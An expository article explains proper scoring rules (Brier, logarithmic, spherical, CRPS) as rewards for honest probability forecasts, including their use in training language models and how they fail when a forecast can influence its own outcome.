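# Proper scoring rules as rewards for predicting outcomes the predictor cannot influence

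## What is a scoring rule, and what does it mean that the forecaster cannot influence the event?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning it a number based on the stated probability and what then happened. Meteorologists have used scoring rules since about 1950 to check rain forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people really believe. The forecasting website Good Judgment Open ranks its users by the Brier score, and Metaculus ranks its users by the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). AI researchers now use scoring rules as rewards when they train language models to forecast. The most important rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than to state the probability she believes. The standard theory assumes that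 the forecaster cannot influence the event.

A payment can reward a forecaster for honesty even though she cannot influence the event, if it depends on both the event and her forecast. Suppose a farmer instead pays a weather forecaster a bonus of 1 whenever it rains. She can't make it rain, so the bonus gives her no reason to forecast honestly, or to forecast at all. If the bonus also depends on her forecast, she can affect it through the forecast she chooses, and a suitable formula makes the honest forecast her best choice.

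### One forecast, step by step

Suppose a farmer asks a forecaster whether it will rain tomorrow. The event is Y, and its outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. After looking at the charts, the forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, so her belief is p = 0.7. The probability she tells the farmer is her report, r, which can differ from her belief. She might say 50% to avoid blame, or 100% to sound authoritative. The next day, a scoring rule S(r, y) determines her reward from the report and the outcome.

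The best-known rule is the Brier score, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes/no event, and written as a reward, it is

S(r, y) = −(r − y)²

so a perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible one earns −1. (Papers usually publish measured Brier scores without the minus sign, in which case lower is better.) Here is what four different reports would earn her:

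| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected score, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The weather settles which of the two middle columns applies. The forecaster only picks the row. Since she doesn't know the column when she picks, the sensible thing to compare is the expected score, which weights each possible reward by how likely she thinks it is:

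expected score = p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

For the honest report this comes to 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21, the best figure in the last column. It is also the best figure for any report between 0 and 100%, though four rows don't prove that. The honest report doesn't get the best score every day. If it rains, the forecaster who exaggerated to 90% scores higher than the honest one.

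*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. The farmer's flat bonus for rain is proper but not strictly proper. Its expected value is 0.7 whatever she reports, so it gives her no incentive to be honest.

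Many natural-looking formulas fail even the weaker test. Suppose the farmer pays r when it rains and 1 − r when it doesn't, so that the forecaster earns the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so she should report 100%. The logarithmic score fixes this by paying the logarithm of that probability, which is ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Confident misses are then heavily penalized, and a forecaster who reports 100% gets minus infinity if the day is dry.

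Strict propriety is a property of the scoring formula. Whether honesty is a real forecaster's best choice also depends on factors such as what she wants and what she can do. Economists call a reward incentive-compatible when honest reporting is the best choice for the person who faces it. A strictly proper rule can fail to be incentive-compatible, for instance when the forecaster can interfere with the event.

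### Calibration is something else

Honesty is often confused with calibration, but they are different. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she says 70%. Calibration applies to a series of forecasts, not to a single one. An honest forecaster may still be badly calibrated because her beliefs are inaccurate.

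Brier examined a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecasters had given rain a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had given it less than 20%. Higher forecasts did go with more rain, but the forecasters were much too sure of rain, and Brier advised them to adjust their scale.

Good calibration doesn't take much skill, either. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Brier worked through ten actual forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. A constant 30% forecast would have had a loss of 0.42, while the actual forecasts had a loss of 0.19. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these losses run from 0 to 2. Halving them puts them on the same scale as the table above.) The actual forecasts had a lower loss because they distinguished wet days from dry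 ones, which a calibration check alone doesn't measure.

### The no-influence condition

Let I stand for everything the forecaster knows when she makes her report. The no-influence condition holds if, for every report r she could make and every action a she could take,

P(Y = 1 | I, do(r), do(a)) = P(Y = 1 | I) = p

In other words, given what she knows, rain is equally likely whatever she says or does. The "do" notation comes from the study of causation and means setting her report to r by intervention, rather than observing that she reported r. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the same notation in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* to describe how a forecast affects its own target.

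A forecaster's reports can be closely correlated with the rain even though she cannot influence it. Over a year, it will rain far more often on the days when a good forecaster says 90% than on the days when she says 10%, and this correlation is what makes her worth paying. It arises because her reports and the rain both depend on the same clouds. If she had swapped two of her reports, just as much rain would have fallen.

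The probabilities in the formula are the forecaster's own, because her incentives depend on how much she believes she can influence the event. A forecaster who believes her rain dance works has a reason to dance and then report a higher probability of rain.

### Influence over the event, influence over the score, and information

Every forecaster influences her score by choosing her report, and scoring rules are built on that influence. The score can also be influenced in an unwanted way, through the measurement of the outcome. The formula uses the recorded outcome, and someone may be able to change the record without changing the weather.

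This may have happened in Paris in April 2026. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, were betting on the day's highest temperature, as measured by a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on April 15 the station recorded a late-afternoon high of 18.8°C, a gentle decline, and then a jump from 16.9°C to 21.9°C within 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. The French forecasting office filed a police complaint about suspected tampering, and from April 19 the Paris bets used a different airport.

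If someone did tamper with the sensor, they had a great deal of influence over the payout without influencing the weather. That damages a scoring rule as much as influencing the weather would, so the no-influence condition has to cover whatever enters the formula. If y is the reading from the sensor at Charles de Gaulle, then a person with access to the sensor can influence the event even though they can't change the weather.

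A forecaster can gather information about an event without influencing it. Suppose she can send up a weather balloon before she reports. The reading will leave her either 90% or 50% sure of rain, and she thinks the two results are equally likely. The balloon doesn't make rain more likely, and the average of 90% and 50% is still 70%. But it raises her expected Brier reward by 0.04. With an honest report, her expected reward is −0.09 after the first result and −0.25 after the second, an average of −0.17, compared with −0.21 without the balloon.

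News coverage of prediction markets tends to treat these things as the same. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather bets on Kalshi, another prediction market, as resting on something people have very little control over and as much harder to insider trade on. Those are separate advantages, because an insider who has seen a company's results before publication may have no power over them. Other traders will object to her knowledge, but a client who pays for forecasts should welcome it. The deal that Gil reports bears on the measurement problem instead, because Kalshi will use The Weather Company's data to verify outcomes for some of its weather markets.

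### Some cases

The forecaster cannot influence the roll of a die thrown by somebody else. She also has no useful information about it, so she reports 1/6 for a six and expects a Brier reward of about −0.14. That is better than the −0.21 she expected for rain, although forecasting the die took no skill, because some events are easier to score well on. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same set of situations.

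Tomorrow's rain meets the condition too, as long as nobody can get at the rain gauge.

The forecaster cannot influence the answer to a question that has already resolved, such as whether it rained in Lyon on some date last spring, because nobody can change the past. A 70% forecast of rain then describes only her ignorance. The danger with such questions is leakage, where the answer reaches her before she makes her forecast. Leakage spoils the test of her skill, but it gives her no influence over the event.

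Whether a forecaster can influence an event depends on the event and on the circumstances of the forecast, including who reads it and what they can do about it. If a famous analyst announces that a bank's shares will probably fall, some holders will sell, and the announcement helps bring about the fall. The same forecast kept in a sealed envelope would not affect the price.

A student who has to state the probability that her own exam answer is right can influence the event, because she writes the answer. She could give an answer she knows is wrong, report 0%, and get a perfect Brier score for her confidence. She can't do this if she states her confidence only after handing in the answer.

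### Where the idea came from

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, at a time when meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to score forecasts. Under many of the systems in use, a forecaster could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by saying what she expected. Brier wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and tested his new score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some forecasters complained, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with any confidence. By the time *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) appeared, the score was one of the most widely used measures for rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service had adopted a slightly modified version.

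The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score soon after, in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The lecture was published the next year and reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. Its summary mentions a link to information theory and a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, with first setting out the general principle clearly. McCarthy also wrote the no-influence condition down as a numbered assumption, which Boeken and colleagues quote: "We assume that neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is the client who pays for the forecast. Including her makes sense because a client who acts on a forecast may change the event even if the forecaster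 can't. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, after which the cases don't rise.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) later described the paper's problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his real probabilities and does the right amount of research, when each experiment costs him something (the balloon, in the example above). His solution was to sell the weatherman the client's business, combined with a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy also admitted that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper affecting the case of just two possible weathers, and that he had never resolved it. Later work made the theory more rigorous, beginning with *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, in which Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised McCarthy's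 description of which rules are proper and already called the score a reward.

### Rewards for a model

In reinforcement learning, "reward" has a narrower meaning. When a language model produces an output, a program computes a number for it, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The model doesn't have to want the reward or know about it. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, and they call one sampled output, together with any reasoning that led to it, a rollout.

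For a forecasting question, the model might produce several rollouts that end in reports of 50%, 70% and 90%. Once the outcome is known, the training program computes S(r, y) for each. In most reinforcement learning, the model's actions change the state of its environment, as when it learns to play a game. Here the outcome is the same for every rollout, and the rewards differ only because the reports do. The farmer's flat bonus would give all three rollouts the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. Under the Brier score, the 90% rollout scores best if it rains and the 50% rollout scores best if it stays dry, so no single day can teach the model to report 70%.

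## How can an event outside the forecaster's control reward honesty?

In the rain example, the honest report had a higher expected score than three alternatives for one belief. A few lines of algebra show that the same is true for every belief and every other report. They also show where the proof depends on the forecaster having no influence over the weather.

### The Brier score

The algebra is tidier with the Brier loss, (r − y)², which the forecaster wants to keep low. Her loss is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. She believes that rain has probability p, so

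expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

This is the line that uses the no-influence condition, because the weights p and 1 − p are the same for every report r that she might consider. Everything after it is school algebra. Multiplying out leaves p − 2pr + r², and subtracting and adding p² turns that into

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Her report appears only in (r − p)², the squared gap between what she says and what she believes. This term is zero if she is honest and positive otherwise. The other term, p(1 − p), is the expected penalty due to her uncertainty about the weather. It is 0.25 for a belief of 50% and zero if she is certain, and no report can reduce it. If her report could change the chance of rain, p would depend on r, and she might gain by misreporting her belief to make the weather more predictable.

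For a belief of 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and reports of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% add 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.09, giving the expected scores in the earlier table. Small lies make very little difference. Rounding 70% up to 71% worsens her expected score by 0.0001.

The same split works for any numerical quantity. The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the quantity plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, as Lindgren (2026) derives in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*. A yes/no event is a quantity that can only be 0 or 1, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p).

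We can also see why honesty is optimal by looking at what happens when the forecaster raises her report slightly. At a report of r, her reward rises at a rate of 2(1 − r) if it rains and falls at a rate of 2r if it doesn't. At 70%, those rates are 0.6 and 1.4. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects to gain at a rate of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and lose at a rate of 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, so she has no reason to change her report. If she believes it is 80%, the expected rates are 0.48 and 0.28, so she should report a higher number. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that every smooth rule that makes honesty optimal must have the same ratio between the two rates, though their size can vary. At a report of 70%, such a rule must take away 7 on dry days for every 3 it adds on wet ones.

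### The logarithmic and spherical scores

For the logarithmic score, the same weighting gives

expected score = p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

Again the weights don't depend on r. Adding and subtracting what an honest report would earn gives

expected score = [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] − [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The bracket without r is minus the Shannon entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. The bracket with r is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the report is from the belief. For honesty to be best, the divergence has to be zero for an honest report and positive for any other. This follows from the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Applied to r/p and to (1 − r)/(1 − p), it gives

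−divergence = p ln(r/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ (r − p) + ((1 − r) − (1 − p)) = 0

with equality only when r = p.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, an honest report has an expected log loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of that belief. Reporting 50% instead adds 0.08 to the expected loss, reporting 90% adds 0.15, and reporting 100% makes it infinite.

Waghmare and Ziegel call the corresponding parts of any scoring rule its entropy and divergence. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (r − p)². This divergence is symmetric, so a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% loses as much as one who believes 90% and reports 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the first loses 0.15 and the second 0.12. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician L. J. Savage that, for yes/no events, any symmetric divergence must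 be a multiple of the Brier score's.

The spherical score comes from psychology. It pays

S(r, 1) = r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) and S(r, 0) = (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

A forecaster's belief can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and her report as an arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r). Her expected spherical score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. She can't change the length of the belief arrow, so she maximizes her expected score by pointing the report arrow in the same direction, which only r = p does.

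### Why the linear score fails

The linear score is the natural-looking payment of r on wet days and 1 − r on dry ones, which led a forecaster with a 70% belief to report 100%. For any belief p, its expected value is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

which is a straight line in r. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should report 100%, and anyone who thinks it less likely should report 0%. Only a forecaster whose belief is exactly 50% has no reason to lie, and for her every report is equally good. In terms of nudges, the linear score adds 1 on wet days for every 1 it takes away on dry ones, whatever the report, and that ratio is right only at 50%.

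These are the expected scores under all four rules for someone who believes 70%:

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear score is easy to adopt by accident because it is one minus the absolute error, 1 − |r − y|, and replacing squared error with absolute error is harmless for many purposes. But Healy notes that absolute error draws out a person's median, whereas squared error draws out the mean. For a yes/no event, the mean is the probability, while the median is 0 or 1, whichever is more likely.

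### A menu of bets

The algebra proves that honesty is best, but it doesn't make very clear how a payoff that depends on the weather rewards it. The economists Chambers, Healy and Lambert give a more helpful description in *Dual Scoring*, where a scoring rule is a menu of payoffs that each depend on what happens, and the forecaster's report is her choice from the menu.

Healy builds up such a menu a few bets at a time. Suppose the farmer offers the forecaster a choice of two tickets, one paying $100 if it rains and the other paying $100 if it doesn't. She will take the rain ticket if she thinks rain is more likely than not, so the farmer learns only which side of 50% her probability of rain is on. Now the farmer adds a ticket that pays $75 whatever happens. The rain ticket is worth more than $75 to her only if her probability of rain is above 75%, and the dry ticket only if it is below 25%,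 so the farmer can now place her probability in one of three ranges. Adding two more tickets, one paying $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't and the other paying the reverse, makes five ranges. If she takes the one that pays $91 if it rains, her probability of rain is between 60% and 85%.

The farmer can go on like this until there is a ticket for every probability. If the ticket labelled r pays 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars when it rains and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars when it doesn't, the menu is the Brier score with $100 added and the units changed. Here are some of its tickets, with what they are worth on average to two people who disagree about the weather:

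| Ticket | Pays if it rains | Pays if it stays dry | Worth at a 70% belief | Worth at a 40% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $30 | $60 |
| 40% | $64 | $84 | $70 | $76 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 | $67 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 | $40 |

Each of them expects the highest payment from the ticket marked with her own belief. Neither can affect the rain, which only determines which of the two sums on her ticket the farmer has to pay. But each chooses which bet to hold, and her belief determines which bet is worth most to her, so the farmer learns her belief from her choice.

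Shopping also explains why this particular set of payments rewards honesty. Suppose the farmer has a stack of coupons that each pay $1 if it rains, one at each price from 1 to 99 cents. The forecaster names a probability, and the farmer sells her every coupon that costs less than that. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, each coupon is worth 70 cents to her. If she says 70%, she gets all the bargains and nothing else. If she says 90%, she also has to buy the coupons priced between 70 and 90 cents, and she expects to lose an average of about 10 cents on each. If she says 50%, she misses the bargains between 50 and 70 cents. Her answer doesn't change the price of any coupon, so lying can only add bad purchases or remove good ones.

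With a coupon at every possible price, spread evenly from 0 to $1, her total profit is r − r²/2 if it rains and −r²/2 if it doesn't. This is half the Brier reward, plus a bonus of a half if it rains, whatever she reports. Healy describes a laboratory version that works the same way. In each of 100 rows, the subject chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays out on it. A subject who lies ends up with the option she likes less in some rows.

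Gneiting and Raftery present Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem that, in effect, every proper rule for yes/no events corresponds to a stack of coupons like this, given some continuity conditions. The rules differ in how many coupons they have at each price. The Brier score has equally many at all prices, while the logarithmic score has more and more as the price approaches $0 or $1, which is why it penalizes confident mistakes so harshly.

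A price can also stand for a practical decision. If it costs $20 to cover a haystack and rain would do $100 of damage to an uncovered one, covering it pays off when the chance of rain is above 20%, just as buying a 20-cent coupon does. The Brier score therefore adds up how well a forecast would have served clients whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. This also makes sense of McCarthy's proposal to sell the weatherman the client's business. An owner deciding whether to cover her own haystack is already choosing between bets on the weather, so she gains nothing by misleading herself.

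### One convex curve behind every proper rule

The menu leads to a general theorem about which scoring rules are proper. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is p, a ticket that pays $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't has an expected payment of 91p + 51(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a straight line from $51 at p = 0 to $91 at p = 1. Every ticket on the menu gives a straight line because its two payments are fixed and, by the no-influence condition, holding the ticket doesn't alter p.

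A forecaster with belief p looks straight up from p and takes the highest line. Call its height G(p):

G(p) = the largest value, over all reports r, of p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

G runs along the top of a collection of straight lines, and it can only switch to a steeper line as p increases. So G is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. If the scoring rule is proper, the line for report r must be the highest one at p = r. That line touches G there and never rises above it elsewhere, so it is a tangent to G.

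The construction also works in reverse. Start with any convex curve G and pay a forecaster who reports r according to the tangent at r. The heights of that tangent at the right and left edges of the graph are the two payments:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. If the forecaster believes p but reports r, her expected reward is the height of this tangent at p, which is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so this is at most G(p), her expected reward if she honestly reports p. At p, the gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected reward she loses by reporting r.

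For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p) and its slope is 2p − 1. Putting these into the two formulas gives −(1 − r)² and −r², and the distance between curve and tangent is (r − p)². The logarithmic score comes from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the spherical score from √(p² + (1 − p)²), the length of the belief arrow. Any other bowl-shaped curve gives its own proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

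The curve of a strictly proper rule has no straight stretches, because a single ticket would be the best choice for every belief along such a stretch. The farmer's flat bonus for rain is the extreme case, with a menu of one ticket and a curve that is a single straight line. Gneiting and Raftery give another example, the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. Its curve is a V with the point at 50%, and its menu is Healy's two-ticket menu. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has no reason to lie, but she earns the same on average whether she reports 51% or 70%.

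The linear score has the same V-shaped curve. The lines for the 0% and 100% tickets run along its two arms, and the lines for all the others pass through the point of the V and lie below the arms everywhere else. The 70% ticket is therefore not the best one for someone who believes 70%, or for anyone else, except that all the tickets tie for someone who believes exactly 50%.

McCarthy stated the theorem in 1956. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, McCarthy gave no proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler later supplied a full one. Savage's 1971 paper has a version for a finite number of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the theorem to practically any kind of outcome, with a one-paragraph proof.

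Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, started from the straight lines. In their model someone reports private information, and the main requirement is that the payoff from any given report be a straight-line function of the true information. The model covers scoring rules and also the allocation of goods to someone who privately knows what they are worth to her, a problem for which economists had separately developed much the same mathematics. Frongillo and Kash also proved that propriety is a local property, meaning that a rule can be shown to be proper by checking only reports close to each belief, because a rule that never rewards a small lie never rewards a big one.

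### More than two outcomes

If the possible outcomes are rain, snow or neither, the forecaster reports a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared errors across the list, and the logarithmic score is still the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The same derivations work with more terms. For example, the expected Brier loss is 1 − Σpᵢ² plus Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)², and again only the squared gaps depend on the report. The curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface over a triangle (or a shape with more corners if there are more outcomes), and the tangent lines become tangent planes.

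With three or more outcomes, the Brier score depends on how the forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the one that did. Suppose one forecaster says 50% rain, 50% snow and 0% neither, another says 50%, 25% and 25%, and it rains. They get the same logarithmic score, but their Brier losses are 0.50 and 0.375. Border sets it as an exercise to show that the logarithmic score, apart from rescaled versions of it, is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

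For a quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, the forecaster can report a whole distribution. The usual scoring rule in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the probability she gives to rainfall of at most x millimetres. For each threshold x, "at most x millimetres" is a yes/no event, and F(x) is her report about it, so it has a Brier score. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

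CRPS(F, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual rainfall y was at most x, and 0 otherwise. Honesty maximizes the expected Brier score at each threshold, so it maximizes the total. The cost of reporting F when her true belief is the distribution Q is ∫ (F(x) − Q(x))² dx.

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of no rain and of exactly 10 mm. If she says so, her F(x) is 0.5 at every threshold between 0 and 10, and her score is −2.5 whether it stays dry or 10 mm falls. If she instead forecasts 5 mm with certainty, she gets −5 in either case. Gneiting and Raftery point out that for a definite forecast the CRPS is the absolute error with a minus sign, and that it is always in the units of the quantity being forecast, here millimetres. The CRPS also gives credit for near misses. The logarithmic score doesn't, because it depends only on the probability given to the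 exact value that occurred.

Improper rules are easy to invent here as well. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from the statistical literature that penalizes a forecast for its variance and for the squared error of its mean. This rewards a forecaster for hiding her uncertainty, even though it is sensible to want forecasts that are both accurate and precise. In the rainfall example, the honest forecast receives a penalty of 25 for the error and another 25 for the variance. The false claim of exactly 5 mm receives only the 25 for the error, because its variance is zero.

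### What a client can safely add to the reward

A client may want to adjust a proper rule, for instance to pay more on important days. Only some adjustments preserve the forecaster's incentive to report honestly.

Adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the forecaster's best report. If the farmer adds h(1) on rainy days and h(0) on dry ones, the forecaster's expected reward goes up by p × h(1) + (1 − p) × h(0), which doesn't depend on the report r. Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant doesn't change the best report either, and Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if they differ only in these two ways. Here too, the forecaster must be unable to influence the outcome, because a $50 bonus for rain would give a forecaster who could make it rain a reason to do so.

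This is useful because the added term can be another forecast's score. The farmer can pay the forecaster her Brier reward minus what a fixed forecast of 30% would have earned. That amount depends on the weather but not on anything she says, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives. For the same reason, engineers can subtract a baseline from the reward when they train a model.

Multiplying the score by something that depends on the outcome is not safe. Suppose the farmer minds forecasting errors more on rainy days, and triples the score whenever it rains. The expected loss becomes 3p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². For a forecaster who believes 70% the weights are now 2.1 and 0.3, where they used to be 0.7 and 0.3. Up to an overall factor of 2.4, she faces the same problem as an honest forecaster whose belief is 2.1/2.4, so her best report is 87.5%. In general, if the factors are w(1) on rainy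 days and w(0) on dry ones, the best report under any strictly proper rule is

r = w(1)p / (w(1)p + w(0)(1 − p))

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan and applies it to how people judge forecasts of extreme events. In public discussion, people tend to look at forecasts only after a disaster has happened. That amounts to a factor of 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else. The formula then gives a best report of 100% whatever the forecaster believes, so she should predict a disaster every day if nobody ever checks the forecasts for quiet days.

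Division causes the same trouble less obviously. Meteorologists often publish "skill scores", which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the standing 30% forecast as the reference, a single day's skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier loss divided by the reference's loss. The reference's loss is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, so her errors count more than five times as much on dry days as on rainy ones. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% should report 30% to maximize her expected skill score. Subtracting the reference's score instead would do no harm. The effect fades when the client averages over many days before dividing, because one day's weather then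 hardly changes the divisor. Some methods for training language models include a similar division, by the spread of rewards, as a standard step.

A client who cares more about some situations than others can weight the score and still reward honesty. The farmer can multiply the score by any positive factor that is fixed before the forecast and doesn't depend on the day's outcome, such as tripling rewards during the harvest. If heavy rain matters most, the farmer can weight the thresholds in the CRPS, as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. For example, every threshold above 50 mm might count ten times over, on wet and dry days alike. The score remains proper because each threshold still has a proper Brier score, and a sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is proper. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*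 (2022) describes this threshold-weighted CRPS as the best known of several solutions, and researchers have used it in a number of studies of extreme weather.

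## What if the forecast can affect the event?

Rain doesn't respond to forecasts, but share prices sometimes do. Take the famous analyst whose forecasts lead some holders to sell a bank's shares, and suppose she publishes the probability that the shares will fall this week. If she says 0%, the chance of a fall is 48%. If she says 100%, it is 68%, and in between it rises in a straight line. When she reports r, the probability is therefore

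p(r) = 0.48 + 0.2r

Only a report of 60% is accurate once she has published it, because 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.60. But if she knows how her readers react and her client pays her the Brier score, a different report would earn her more on average.

### The influence term

Her expected score is now

p(r) × S(r, 1) + (1 − p(r)) × S(r, 0)

When she raises her report slightly, the two payments change, as they did for the rain forecaster. The weights on them change as well. Differentiating gives the rate at which her expected score rises:

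p(r)S′(r, 1) + (1 − p(r))S′(r, 0) + p′(r)[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]

Here S′ is the rate at which a payment changes as the report rises, and p′(r) is the rate at which the probability changes (0.2 for the analyst). Under a smooth proper rule, the first two terms cancel when the report is accurate. The third term is her influence times the extra amount she earns if the shares fall. It is zero only if she has no influence at that point or if both outcomes pay her the same. Otherwise she can raise her expected score by reporting a slightly inaccurate probability.

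For the Brier score, the first two terms add up to 2(p(r) − r), and the two payments differ by 2r − 1. If her best report is somewhere between 0 and 100%, the total must be zero there, so

r − p(r) = p′(r) × (r − 0.5)

The analyst's best report is about 63.3%, and the true probability is then about 60.7%. Splitting her expected loss into the two parts from the rain example shows why:

| Report | True probability | Loss from uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Loss from inaccuracy, (r − p)² | Expected score |
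|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | −0.2400 |
| 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.2386 | 0.0007 | −0.2393 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.2356 | 0.0064 | −0.2420 |

By exaggerating, she makes the fall more likely and therefore easier to predict. Up to a point, this raises her expected score more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

She gains very little here, but she would gain much more if her influence were stronger. If the probability were 0.24 + 0.6r, the accurate report would still be 60%, with an expected score of −0.24. Her best report would be 100%, which would push the true probability to 84% and raise her expected score to −0.16. When the probability changes linearly with the report and the slope is above one half, the report with the best expected Brier score is always an extreme one, either 0% or 100%.

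If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the analyst should shade her report towards 50% instead. With p(r) = 0.72 − 0.2r, the accurate report is again 60%, but she maximizes her expected score by reporting about 58.6%, which raises the true probability to 60.3%.

A bonus that depends only on the outcome gives the analyst more reason to exaggerate, because exaggerating makes the bonus more likely. The stack of coupons described earlier includes such a bonus, which is harmless for a rain forecaster, who can't affect the weather. If the analyst is paid in coupons, her expected payment is highest when she reports 80%, even though the true probability would then be 64%.

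### How badly do proper rules fail?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed two kinds of influence. In one, the probability moves towards the forecast, as in the analyst's case. In the other, a confident forecast moves the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. Chan proved that, under either kind, no strictly proper rule makes the event's original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

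The exception arises because Chan's rules treat the two outcomes symmetrically, so a report of 50% earns the same score whichever outcome occurs, and the influence term is zero. A report of 50% can still score badly. If p(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, it is accurate but earns a lower expected Brier score than any other report.

Chan also considered fining forecasters when an audit exposes a misreport. If the analyst's expected fine is the squared gap between her report and 60%, her best report drops from 63.3% to 61.25%. Larger fines bring it closer to 60%, but no finite fine of this type makes it exactly 60%, because the fine for a tiny exaggeration is almost nothing. In Chan's model, combining the fine with a fixed salary does make 60% her best report. But the auditor then needs to know the true probability, and Chan doesn't see how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

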